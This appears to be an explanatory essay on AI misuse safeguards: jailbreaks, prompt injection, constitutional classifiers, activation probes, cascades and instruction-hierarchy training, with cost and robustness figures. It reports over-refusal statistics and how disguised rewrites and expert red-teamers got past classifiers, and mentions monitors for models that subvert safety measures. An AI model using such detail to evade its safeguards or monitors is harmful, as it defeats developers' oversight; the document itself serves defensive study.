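# Publishing Research on Adversarial Robustness and Misuse Prevention for Other AI Developers to Copy

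## What work is at issue, and what would it mean to copy it?

Adversarial robustness and misuse prevention are the parts of AI safety work that keep a deployed model from giving harmful help when someone tries to get it to. A developer (a company or group that trains AI models or offers them to users) usually runs its model on its own machines. People reach the model over the internet, through a chat page or an API, which lets other software send the model text and get text back. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can inspect it, decline it or cut an answer off midway. A safeguard is any measure that stops the model from giving harmful help, whether the developer trains it into the model or builds it around the model.

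Most of this work happens inside companies that compete with one another. In October 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who grades AI companies on their safety work, proposed in AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* that companies do safety research and share it as a public good, so that powerful AI is safer even if another company builds it. For defences against misuse, that means giving competitors something they can copy.

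### Who attacks a deployed model

Sometimes the attacker is the user. Someone asks for help with a weapon or a break-in, is refused, and rewords the request. A jailbreak is an input written to make the model give help that its safeguards should block. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, because whoever finds one does not need a new jailbreak for each request.

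In other cases the user is the victim. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that a model reads on the user's behalf, telling it, for example, to forward a password or buy the wrong thing. Models differ widely in how well they resist this. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of such weaknesses. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers who had 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Nemotron is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and remove any safeguards placed around it. A gap that large is a good reason to want the better defences copied, but it doesn't show that secret know-how explains the difference, since Nvidia may have put less effort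 into the problem.

### The path of a request

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with its Astra model in September, has enough detail to follow one request from start to finish. Suppose a user asks Astra to demonstrate that a flaw in a program can be exploited. The request is "dual-use" because defenders need such demonstrations to decide what to fix first, and attackers want them to carry out attacks.

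The answer depends partly on who is asking. OpenAI gives looser settings to security professionals it has verified through an access programme, while accounts it rates as higher-risk get stricter settings, under which the model refuses most dual-use work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks like this one without the looser settings and 92% with them. Anthropic sells its stricter and looser configurations under different names. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

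A misuse classifier is a model that reads inputs, outputs or both and flags those that look harmful. OpenAI runs a fast one on every conversation. It detects only whether the conversation is about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, and it passes whatever it flags to a slower check.

Astra itself may also refuse. OpenAI trains it to turn down tasks that company policy disallows, and to keep refusing when a user tries a jailbreak, such as a clever rewording. If Astra starts to answer, OpenAI can use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) instead of its text. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check reviews the content, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI pauses answers this way only for higher-risk uses, but the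 fast topical check on every conversation also relies partly on probes.

The slower check is a reasoning model that classifies the response using a list of threats and blocks it if it ranks as high-risk. OpenAI describes this model as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model (a misuse classifier released for others to run beside their own models).

Review continues after the conversation ends. An account that crosses a risk threshold can get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, move it to stricter blocking, suggest that its owner apply for verified access, or ban it.

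Prompt injection needs a somewhat different defence, because checking the account doesn't help when the user is honest and the hostile text arrives later, in a web page. Much of the defence comes from the model's training. OpenAI also runs a monitor alongside Astra that looks for actions outside the user's instructions, such as sending off sensitive data. The monitor's stated purpose is to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, but presumably it would also catch some agents redirected by a planted instruction.

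Each of these layers can fail by letting harm through or by blocking legitimate work. The usual measure of the second failure is the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model. It also blocked 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%.

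Developers look for the first failure by red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards in order to measure them. For Astra, OpenAI hired four outside firms and also ran automated attacks. In one measured portion of the automated work, the model under attack alone used about 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI aims to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive to find, and does not expect to eliminate them.

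Some of these layers would be much easier for another developer to copy than others. The reasoning model reads text, so in principle it could work alongside any developer's model. The rules about accounts are procedures that a competitor could adopt from a written description. A probe, including any in the topical check, works only with the model it was built for, because activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune a new one each time. A competitor could copy the method for building a probe but not the probe itself, and the same is true of a model's trained tendency to refuse. Even OpenAI can't assume its methods will work equally well on a new model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, the November 2026 successor to GPT-6 Astra, at first resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor had, and that OpenAI adjusted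 what the new model would refuse.

### Why more now rests on these safeguards

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or that people can use it safely despite those abilities. In a 2025 post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman described companies moving from the first argument to the second. Until about May of that year, the leading companies said that their models lacked dangerous abilities. By the end of August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had each said that its most powerful model might substantially help extremists (though not states) make biological weapons. The case for releasing those models then depended on their safeguards working and on nobody stealing their parameters.

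The four companies disclosed very different amounts about those safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline and decent evidence of robustness, though not a complete argument for safety. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing. xAI said that it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were, and its model did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent. (He allowed that xAI might have meant its safeguards to be narrow.)

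Cyberattacks joined the list in 2026. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the release to strengthen its protections, which by its own assessment now "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

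Stein-Perlman doesn't rank misuse through an API very high among the dangers. He worries more about stolen parameters and models that pursue their own goals, and he thinks developers largely know how to prevent misuse. One reason he gives is that a developer only has to keep its model from adding to what people can already get from open-weight models, stolen models and models with weak safeguards. This also means that a strong safeguard on one model prevents little harm while an equally capable but less guarded model is available elsewhere. That seems to me the best argument for spreading good safeguards to other developers.

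Capabilities can also spread without the safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes people training a second model on the outputs of a stronger one. The second model can pick up some of the stronger one's skill at cybersecurity or biology, and nothing obliges its owner to add safeguards. Published defences would help only if that owner is careless rather than hostile.

### Work the developer needs anyway

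This work is product-adjacent, meaning the developer needs it to sell its current product. A business won't connect an AI agent to its mailboxes if any incoming message can take the agent over, and it won't keep paying for a model that keeps refusing ordinary work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), when OpenAI tightened its cybersecurity restrictions for GPT-6.2, it conceded that the change would limit some legitimate research and that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks. A competitor with a more precise classifier could have stopped the same attacks while frustrating fewer customers.

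Research on hypothetical future systems is different. Stein-Perlman's 2024 list also asks companies to prepare for models that behave well under observation while working to subvert their developers' safety measures. When he wrote it, few customers would have paid extra for that. (The boundary moves, though. The monitor that OpenAI runs beside Astra comes out of its work on this problem, and business customers can now get alerts from it.)

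A developer will therefore fund a good deal of misuse prevention without being urged to, which isn't true of more speculative safety research. It also has a commercial reason to keep the results private, since sharing them would mean giving up whatever advantage they bring.

### Degrees of release

A developer can mean quite different things by "publishing a defence", and what a competitor can do afterwards depends on which one it means.

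| What the developer releases | What another developer gains | What it must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that a defence exists | Knowledge that a competitor thought it worth having | Nearly everything |
| A results report | A sense of how much protection is achievable, and at what cost in false refusals | The method |
| A reproducible paper | The method, in enough detail to rebuild it | Code, training data, test attacks |
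| Code and data | Most of the ingredients | Computing power and adaptation to its own model |
| A downloadable guard model | A working misuse classifier | Its own policy, and staff to act on what the classifier flags |
| Private sharing | Any of the above | A place among the recipients |

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has an example of the barest form, a sentence in which the company says that it makes the model more robust by "adding safeguards to refuse requests that may lead to foreseeable harm". Nobody could build anything from that.

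The jailbreak figures in the Astra card are a results report. On one set of attacks seeking high-risk biological help, OpenAI's previous model refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI discloses that it built the set from attacks designed to beat its earlier models, so the comparison favors Astra. Still, a competitor learns that training can raise the refusal rate substantially, and that OpenAI did this by training against automated attackers.

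Results reports also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) points out that the cards show how safeguards performed at launch, not later. When SecureBio began repeating its biology test, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign questions to 57% in early November 2026. Developers can also withhold parts of a report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions.

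With papers, code and data, a competitor can begin to rebuild a defence. *AI labs can boost external safety research* surveyed what companies had given outside researchers beyond their published papers. It credited Google DeepMind with sharing materials for reproducing some of its tests for dangerous capabilities, along with tools for studying the inner workings of its Gemma models. Both help researchers, but neither is a safeguard that another developer could deploy.

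Private sharing differs from the other forms in its audience, and it can include as much detail as the parties like. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exists partly for this purpose. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, its mandate includes sharing safety information among companies, governments, academics and civil society. In a related practice, staged disclosure, whoever finds a weakness tells the affected developers first and the public later, or in less detail.

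### Stein-Perlman's reservations

The 2024 proposal is one line in a post that its author called rough and incomplete, and he mostly did not argue for the items on his list. He thought a responsible company should adopt them even if its rivals did not, because the gain in safety was worth the loss in competitiveness. He was less sure about misuse prevention, and wrote in a footnote that he was unsure whether it is cost-effective, since misuse has "positive second-order effects". He doesn't explain the phrase, but he probably means that visible, limited misuse would push people to take the larger dangers seriously.

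Another footnote to the AI Lab Watch post gives two reservations about sharing. One is that some safety research also improves capabilities. How much this applies to misuse prevention probably depends on the defence. A competitor would learn little about building a stronger model from a classifier that checks finished text, but might learn quite a lot from a method for training agents to stay on task through hours of distraction.

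The other reservation is that some defences work better when they are secret. Stein-Perlman says that hiding a measure's existence can help when the measure is meant to contain a scheming model, but that for adversarial robustness only the details need hiding. If he is right, a developer risks little by saying that it runs classifiers and reporting how well they work. Publishing enough detail for others to reproduce them would be riskier, and releasing a guard model would be riskiest, because an attacker can download it and practise against it in private. OpenAI gives its own red-teamers its internal safeguard policies because the policies make weaknesses easier to find, but whether outside attackers gain much from what developers publish is a separate, empirical question.

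Despite both reservations, he kept the proposal and still thought a lot of safety research was good to publish. For the harder cases, he suggested that a company could sometimes get most of the benefit with little of the downside by telling only other labs. He did not say which defences he would treat this way.

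## How do the published misuse classifiers work, and what do they cost to run?

Misuse classifiers are probably the best-documented safeguard for another developer to copy. Anthropic published a full design in January 2025 and a successor that is far cheaper to run in January 2026. Google DeepMind published its work on probes for Gemini that same month. The three papers give training procedures, formulas and running costs. They also leave things out, and some of their headline numbers describe different systems, so a second developer would need some care to work out what it would be getting.

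### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a document that lists in ordinary English the kinds of content a classifier should block and the kinds it should allow. The paper includes one full constitution, on chemical weapons. Its harmful section covers acquiring, producing and weaponizing certain internationally controlled chemicals. The harmless section is much longer and includes the chemistry of cooking and high-school laboratory procedures. It also includes harmful content unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing scams, because Anthropic wanted this classifier to block only chemical weapons content.

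Anthropic then used a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse, to turn the rules into training examples. The model wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out any refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier would learn to recognize the content however someone worded it. They also added ordinary requests and answers from contractors, not from customers' conversations. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data, which is much quicker than collecting and labelling conversations by hand.

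The harmless rules spare legitimate users and also help stop attacks. Including the data generated from them improved robustness against attacks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that can't distinguish a chemistry lesson from a weapons recipe needs a lenient threshold to avoid blocking the lessons, which also lets attacks through.

Anthropic used this data to fine-tune (train further) two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's whole request. The output classifier reads the reply without the request. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore see text as the model writes it, instead of waiting for the system to check a finished reply.

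Stopping a response partway only helps if the system stops it early enough. Sharma and colleagues looked at what an attacker would already have seen when the output classifier stopped the response, and found harmful information in 117 of about 10,000 attempted jailbreaks. The system also can't undo a stop, and training has to account for that. Training first grades the estimate at each token separately, which keeps learning stable, then gradually shifts to grading the highest estimate so far, because that determines whether the user gets cut off.

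### Two systems behind the 2025 results

The first system was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which was too much for a usable product.

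The second system covered only chemical weapons and used smaller, cheaper classifiers. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks that differed from those in its training data, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. It raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This system was practical to deploy, but human red-teamers did not attack it. The 2025 paper therefore doesn't show that any single system was both practical and able to resist the kind of human attack that the first system withstood for thousands of hours.

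Sharma and colleagues partly closed that gap. They retrained the classifiers for the wider set of weapons using the improved method, which brought refusals down to about 1.74% of traffic. They then replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, and fewer got through than with the prototype. This is weaker evidence than a new round of attacks, because the red-teamers had written those prompts to beat a different system. The replay does show how much classifiers add to a model's own training. With training alone, about 14% of the sampled prompts succeeded. Adding the prototype's input classifier cut that to 2%, and also adding its output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

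An average refusal rate can also hide large differences between users. On chemistry conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs, the chemical-weapons classifiers blocked another 3.4% of requests, on top of the 3.6% that the model already refused. On the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, they wrongly blocked 26%. A working chemist would notice this safeguard far more than most customers would. Larger classifiers cost more to run but generally made fewer of these mistakes, so better underlying models should help.

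The 23.7% is an estimate based on Anthropic's public prices. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and replies about 600, so the input classifier does about 97% of the reading. A developer whose customers send short questions and want long answers would probably see a figure below 23.7%, because a classifier only reads the reply that the main model has to write, and reading costs less per token than writing.

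A second developer could use a lot of this directly. Besides the chemical-weapons rules, Sharma and colleagues published the instructions that frame the input classifier's task, the formula for training the output classifier, and a page of practical tips. For example, they got the best results by starting from a model fresh out of pretraining, because later training as an assistant instills broader concepts of harm that conflict with the written rules. The second developer would still need its own helpful-only model, and would have to write the rules for biology and other domains and generate the training data. Sharma and colleagues also didn't release a finished classifier that others could download and run, as developers of guard models have. They say they withheld some details for security.

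### Judging the reply in context

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the older design further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found that it was weak because it checked requests and replies separately. Some requests look harmless until the model starts to answer, and some replies look harmless without the request. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which checks the request first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes, with the whole conversation available each time. They didn't need a new training method, because their existing input classifiers already worked well in the new role.

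To compare systems, Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack them, this time with eight target questions on weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They divided the number of such vulnerabilities by the number of queries the attackers had sent, because some systems had been attacked much more than others. The older design had 0.0187 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, and the exchange classifier had 0.0089. But the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing power, mainly because a larger model now read the replies.

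### How a cascade saves money

The next step was a cascade, in which a cheap first stage screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a better, more expensive second stage. OpenAI's checks on Astra work this way. The first stage can be fairly inaccurate, because flagging a harmless exchange leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first stage looks for a subject, while theirs looks for attempted jailbreaks. Screening by subject presumably escalates many harmless exchanges, such as ordinary biology homework.

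The average cost per exchange is easy to work out. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs of running each stage once, and let $p$ be the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on:

$$\text{average cost} = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The whole cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second stage on everything (0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433), and the first stage accounted for about 77% of that total.

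The first-stage classifier is cheaper per run than the second, but it runs every time, so it accounts for about 77% of the total cost. Making the second stage twice as efficient would reduce the total by only about 12%.

The two-stage system used 5.4 times less computing power than the single exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of the reduction, since the researchers had also moved to newer models and improved their software. Even when used alone, the new second-stage classifier needed a third of the computing power of the old exchange classifier. Robustness was about the same, at 0.0088 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, and no attack from the bounty programme got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

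According to the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty with no winner is therefore decent evidence that a system is hard to break, but it doesn't prove that skilled, well-equipped attackers would fail.

### Probes

A language model computes its activations in a series of layers, with a separate list for each layer. The developer has already paid to compute them, so a probe costs almost nothing extra to run. Anthropic's probe calculates the following at each token:

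$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, taken from every layer and joined end to end. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in the list $W$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$. The total, $z_t$, can be any number. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns it into a probability, with a total of zero giving 0.5. Training the probe means finding good values for $W$ and $b$, and doesn't change the model.

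Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, to show how much less computation a probe needs than a separate classifier. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

This simple probe has two problems. One is that a single odd token can produce a very high score and stop a harmless reply. In training, the researchers therefore replaced each score with the average over the last $M$ tokens:

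$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They found that $M = 16$ worked best. Suppose that fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8. The probe would give the odd token a probability of harm above 99.9% by itself, but the average of the sixteen scores is about −1.4, which corresponds to 20%. Harmful content usually keeps the score high for many tokens in a row, so averaging does little to hide it. (In deployment the probe uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because the system then has to store only one number.)

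The other problem comes from the training labels. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two replies that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would tell the probe that the paragraph is harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would settle on 50%. The researchers avoided this by weighting the tokens unequally:

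$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \cdot \text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label $y$, which is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The weight $w_t$ increases with the probe's score, and $\tau$ controls how sharply. With $\tau = 1$, the value Anthropic used, a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as a token with a score of −3. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty if its score rises later. In a harmless exchange, most of the penalty falls on the token where the probe came closest to a false alarm, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to cut off the reply.

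On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. Probes that used fewer layers did worse, as did probes trained without the averaging or the weighting. The best probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifier did. But the two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores caught more attacks than either alone.

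### The combined system and its numbers

In Anthropic's final design, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system decides whether to block the reply based on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's score.

Most of the saving follows from the cost formula. With $c_1$ close to zero and $p$ at 5.5%, the average cost is about 0.055 units, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

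| Anthropic system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
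| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving in the paper's abstract is relative to the single exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Compared with the older design, the saving is about 29-fold. If the older design added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 system did, the new one would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the guarded models and the classifiers differed between the two papers.

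The red-teaming results are good but rest on small counts. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, they would have found only three or four such vulnerabilities in that many queries, so luck could account for much of the difference. The evidence is better for the general idea of reading requests and replies together. The three systems that do so had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate. This comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic raised the rewards, replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers more guidance partway through the series. The paper doesn't report whether outside experts like those who broke the two-stage system also broke the final one.

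To measure refusals, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in "shadow deployment" on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, recording what it would have blocked without letting it block anything. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, which the researchers compare with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Over ten million exchanges, that would mean 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000.

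That comparison probably overstates the improvement. The 0.38% comes from 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, by a system that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers rebuilt the older design for the second paper, it refused 0.073% of traffic, or 7,300 exchanges in ten million. The final system refused about a third fewer than that, but more than the two-stage cascade, which would have refused 3,600. Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably real attempts to get harmful help, so the false refusal rate must be lower than 0.05%, but the paper doesn't report how much lower.

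In my view, the more important advance is that one system now both withstands red-teaming and refuses little traffic. The prototype that withstood the 2025 red-teaming refused 44% of traffic. The 2026 system refused a tiny fraction of that while withstanding a smaller but still substantial red-teaming effort, and it is cheap enough to run that developers have little excuse for leaving it out.

Of Anthropic's two papers, the 2026 one is more useful to copy. A competitor could use its architecture, probe formula, loss, and settings for $M$, $\tau$ and the final weighting unchanged. It could also save some effort by reading which changes made little difference in the experiments. For instance, the probe needed only about a quarter of the training examples, and harmful-or-harmless labels worked about as well as graded scores from a large classifier. The competitor would still have to train the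 probe on its own model's activations, choose thresholds for its own traffic, and pay people to attack the result.

A developer copying the classifiers would also have to get the surrounding software right. During the 2025 bounty, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend testing the system end to end.

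### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to classify because so many are dual-use. The probes check only what the user sends, not the model's reply.

The main difficulty in building probes for Gemini was the length of the inputs. Gemini accepts around a million tokens, enough for several software projects, and a harmful request might take up only one sentence of that. A simple probe that averages its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs, because the harmless text diluted the signal. An "attention probe", which learns which tokens to give more weight, missed 88%. Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution but can cause more false alarms, since any one of the million tokens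 could trigger one. One probe of this type caught every attack in the long inputs but wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless ones.

Training on long inputs fixed the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers preferred to find a design that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones. Their selected probe passes the activations from one middle layer through a small neural network, which gives each token $j$ a score $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$. It then calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

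$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

The full version has ten sets of these scores and weights. Ten tokens are few enough that the surrounding text can't dilute a harmful sentence, and averaging over them reduces the effect of one odd token. Anthropic's 16-token average also reduces that effect. The selected probe, which was trained without any long inputs, missed 3% of the attacks in long inputs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless long inputs.

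The team also tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that also relied on the highest-scoring tokens and performed about as well as the researchers' own design.

To rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combined all the error rates into one number, giving by far the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The selected probe had an error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model instructed to act as a classifier, had an error of 2.04%, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.21%. The researchers write that one of the probes beat all the language models, but their main table of results doesn't support this. Under another weighting, which they report in an appendix, the best probes do beat the language models. The two approaches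 seem comparable in accuracy, and the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

Google DeepMind's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. The probe's score settles a case when it is very low or very high, and only the uncertain cases in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either part alone, although the error bars are wide and overlap. Flash would process only a small share of the traffic, which the main text gives as 8% and an appendix gives as about 3% for the same setting.

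The probes did much worse against deliberate evasion. When the researchers had a language model rewrite harmful requests to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, because Anthropic worked on different harms and counted only attacks that answered most of a set of questions. A developer that copied only the Gemini probe would have a cheap filter for careless misuse but would need a stronger defence behind it.

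The paper reports that these findings "informed" the probes now running in the public versions of Gemini. It doesn't specify which design Google deployed, how much traffic the probes flag, or what happens to a flagged request. Anthropic's paper gives more detail on the first two points, since it describes a particular system and includes a month of results from real traffic.

Google DeepMind published at least as much about how to build a probe. Kramár and colleagues give formulas for every design they tried, the training settings, and pseudocode for AlphaEvolve's best result. The training set they list has only 3,175 examples, so a small team with suitable data could repeat the work. They also advise trying many random starting points for each probe, but found that choosing a better design typically helped about 13 times as much. They did not release the cyber datasets or the prompt they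 used to generate disguised attacks. They also tested their designs outside Google's own systems, using public datasets and the open-weight model Gemma 2. In those tests, the ordinary attention probe did about as well as the new designs, so a developer that handles only short inputs might not need them.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic disagree on whether to save activations to disk before training a probe. Google DeepMind recommends saving them, so that researchers can try many probe designs quickly. Anthropic recommends recomputing them during training, because moving the saved data took longer than generating it again. Kramár and colleagues think the advice differs because their probe at Google DeepMind uses one layer, while Anthropic's uses all of them, which multiplies the amount of data to store. Another developer should therefore choose its probe first and then follow the advice for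 that type of probe.

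## What has been published on making models and agents resist adversarial inputs?

Misuse classifiers detect harmful content, and a planted instruction may not contain any. "Forward this message to the address below" is an ordinary request when it comes from the user. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models working as agents, found that safety classifiers designed for chat did poorly at detecting instructions planted in the material an agent works with. Developers have therefore also published defences that change the model or the software through which it acts. These defences involve training the model on attacks and teaching it whose instructions take priority, letting it reason longer before it answers, or building the agent so that text from strangers can't trigger a sensitive action.

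*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that is useful for comparing these approaches. A user asks an assistant to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. In one of the emails, an attacker tells the assistant to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The assistant has to read that email to do its job, and it has a tool for sending mail.

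### Teaching a model whose instructions count

A language model receives the user's request and an attacker's email as parts of one long text, and without special training it may give them equal weight. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed training OpenAI's models to rank instructions by their source. The system message, written by the company that builds the application, ranks first, followed by the user's messages and then text that arrives through tools, such as a web page or an email. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for $1.

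The researchers generated training examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They also trained a separate model to write injections for web pages, rewarding it whenever an injection confused the target model.

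In the email example, a model with this training should write the summary and send it to the manager as if the planted instruction weren't there. Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem by treating every instruction that arrives through a tool as a conflict. That works for a summary, but it would frustrate a user who wants the assistant to carry out a colleague's emailed request.

The method improved the robustness of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by up to 63% across the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks. Writing the ranking into the system message, without any training, worked much less well. General ability barely changed, but the model rejected too many harmless prompts in two tests, one using questions about its system message and the other using requests that looked like jailbreaks. The researchers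 had designed both tests to provoke this mistake, so ordinary users would presumably see it less often.

OpenAI returned to the idea in 2026 with a training set for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on a task. A model can score well in such training by refusing too much. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes OpenAI's set, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, along with new attacks generated during training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, report that training on the set raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, helpfulness on general safety tests improved, and the researchers saw little loss of capability.

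### Training against the worst attack available

The new attacks in OpenAI's set are a form of adversarial training, in which a developer looks for inputs that make the model fail and trains it to handle them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, give the standard formula:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x)),\, y\big)\right]$$

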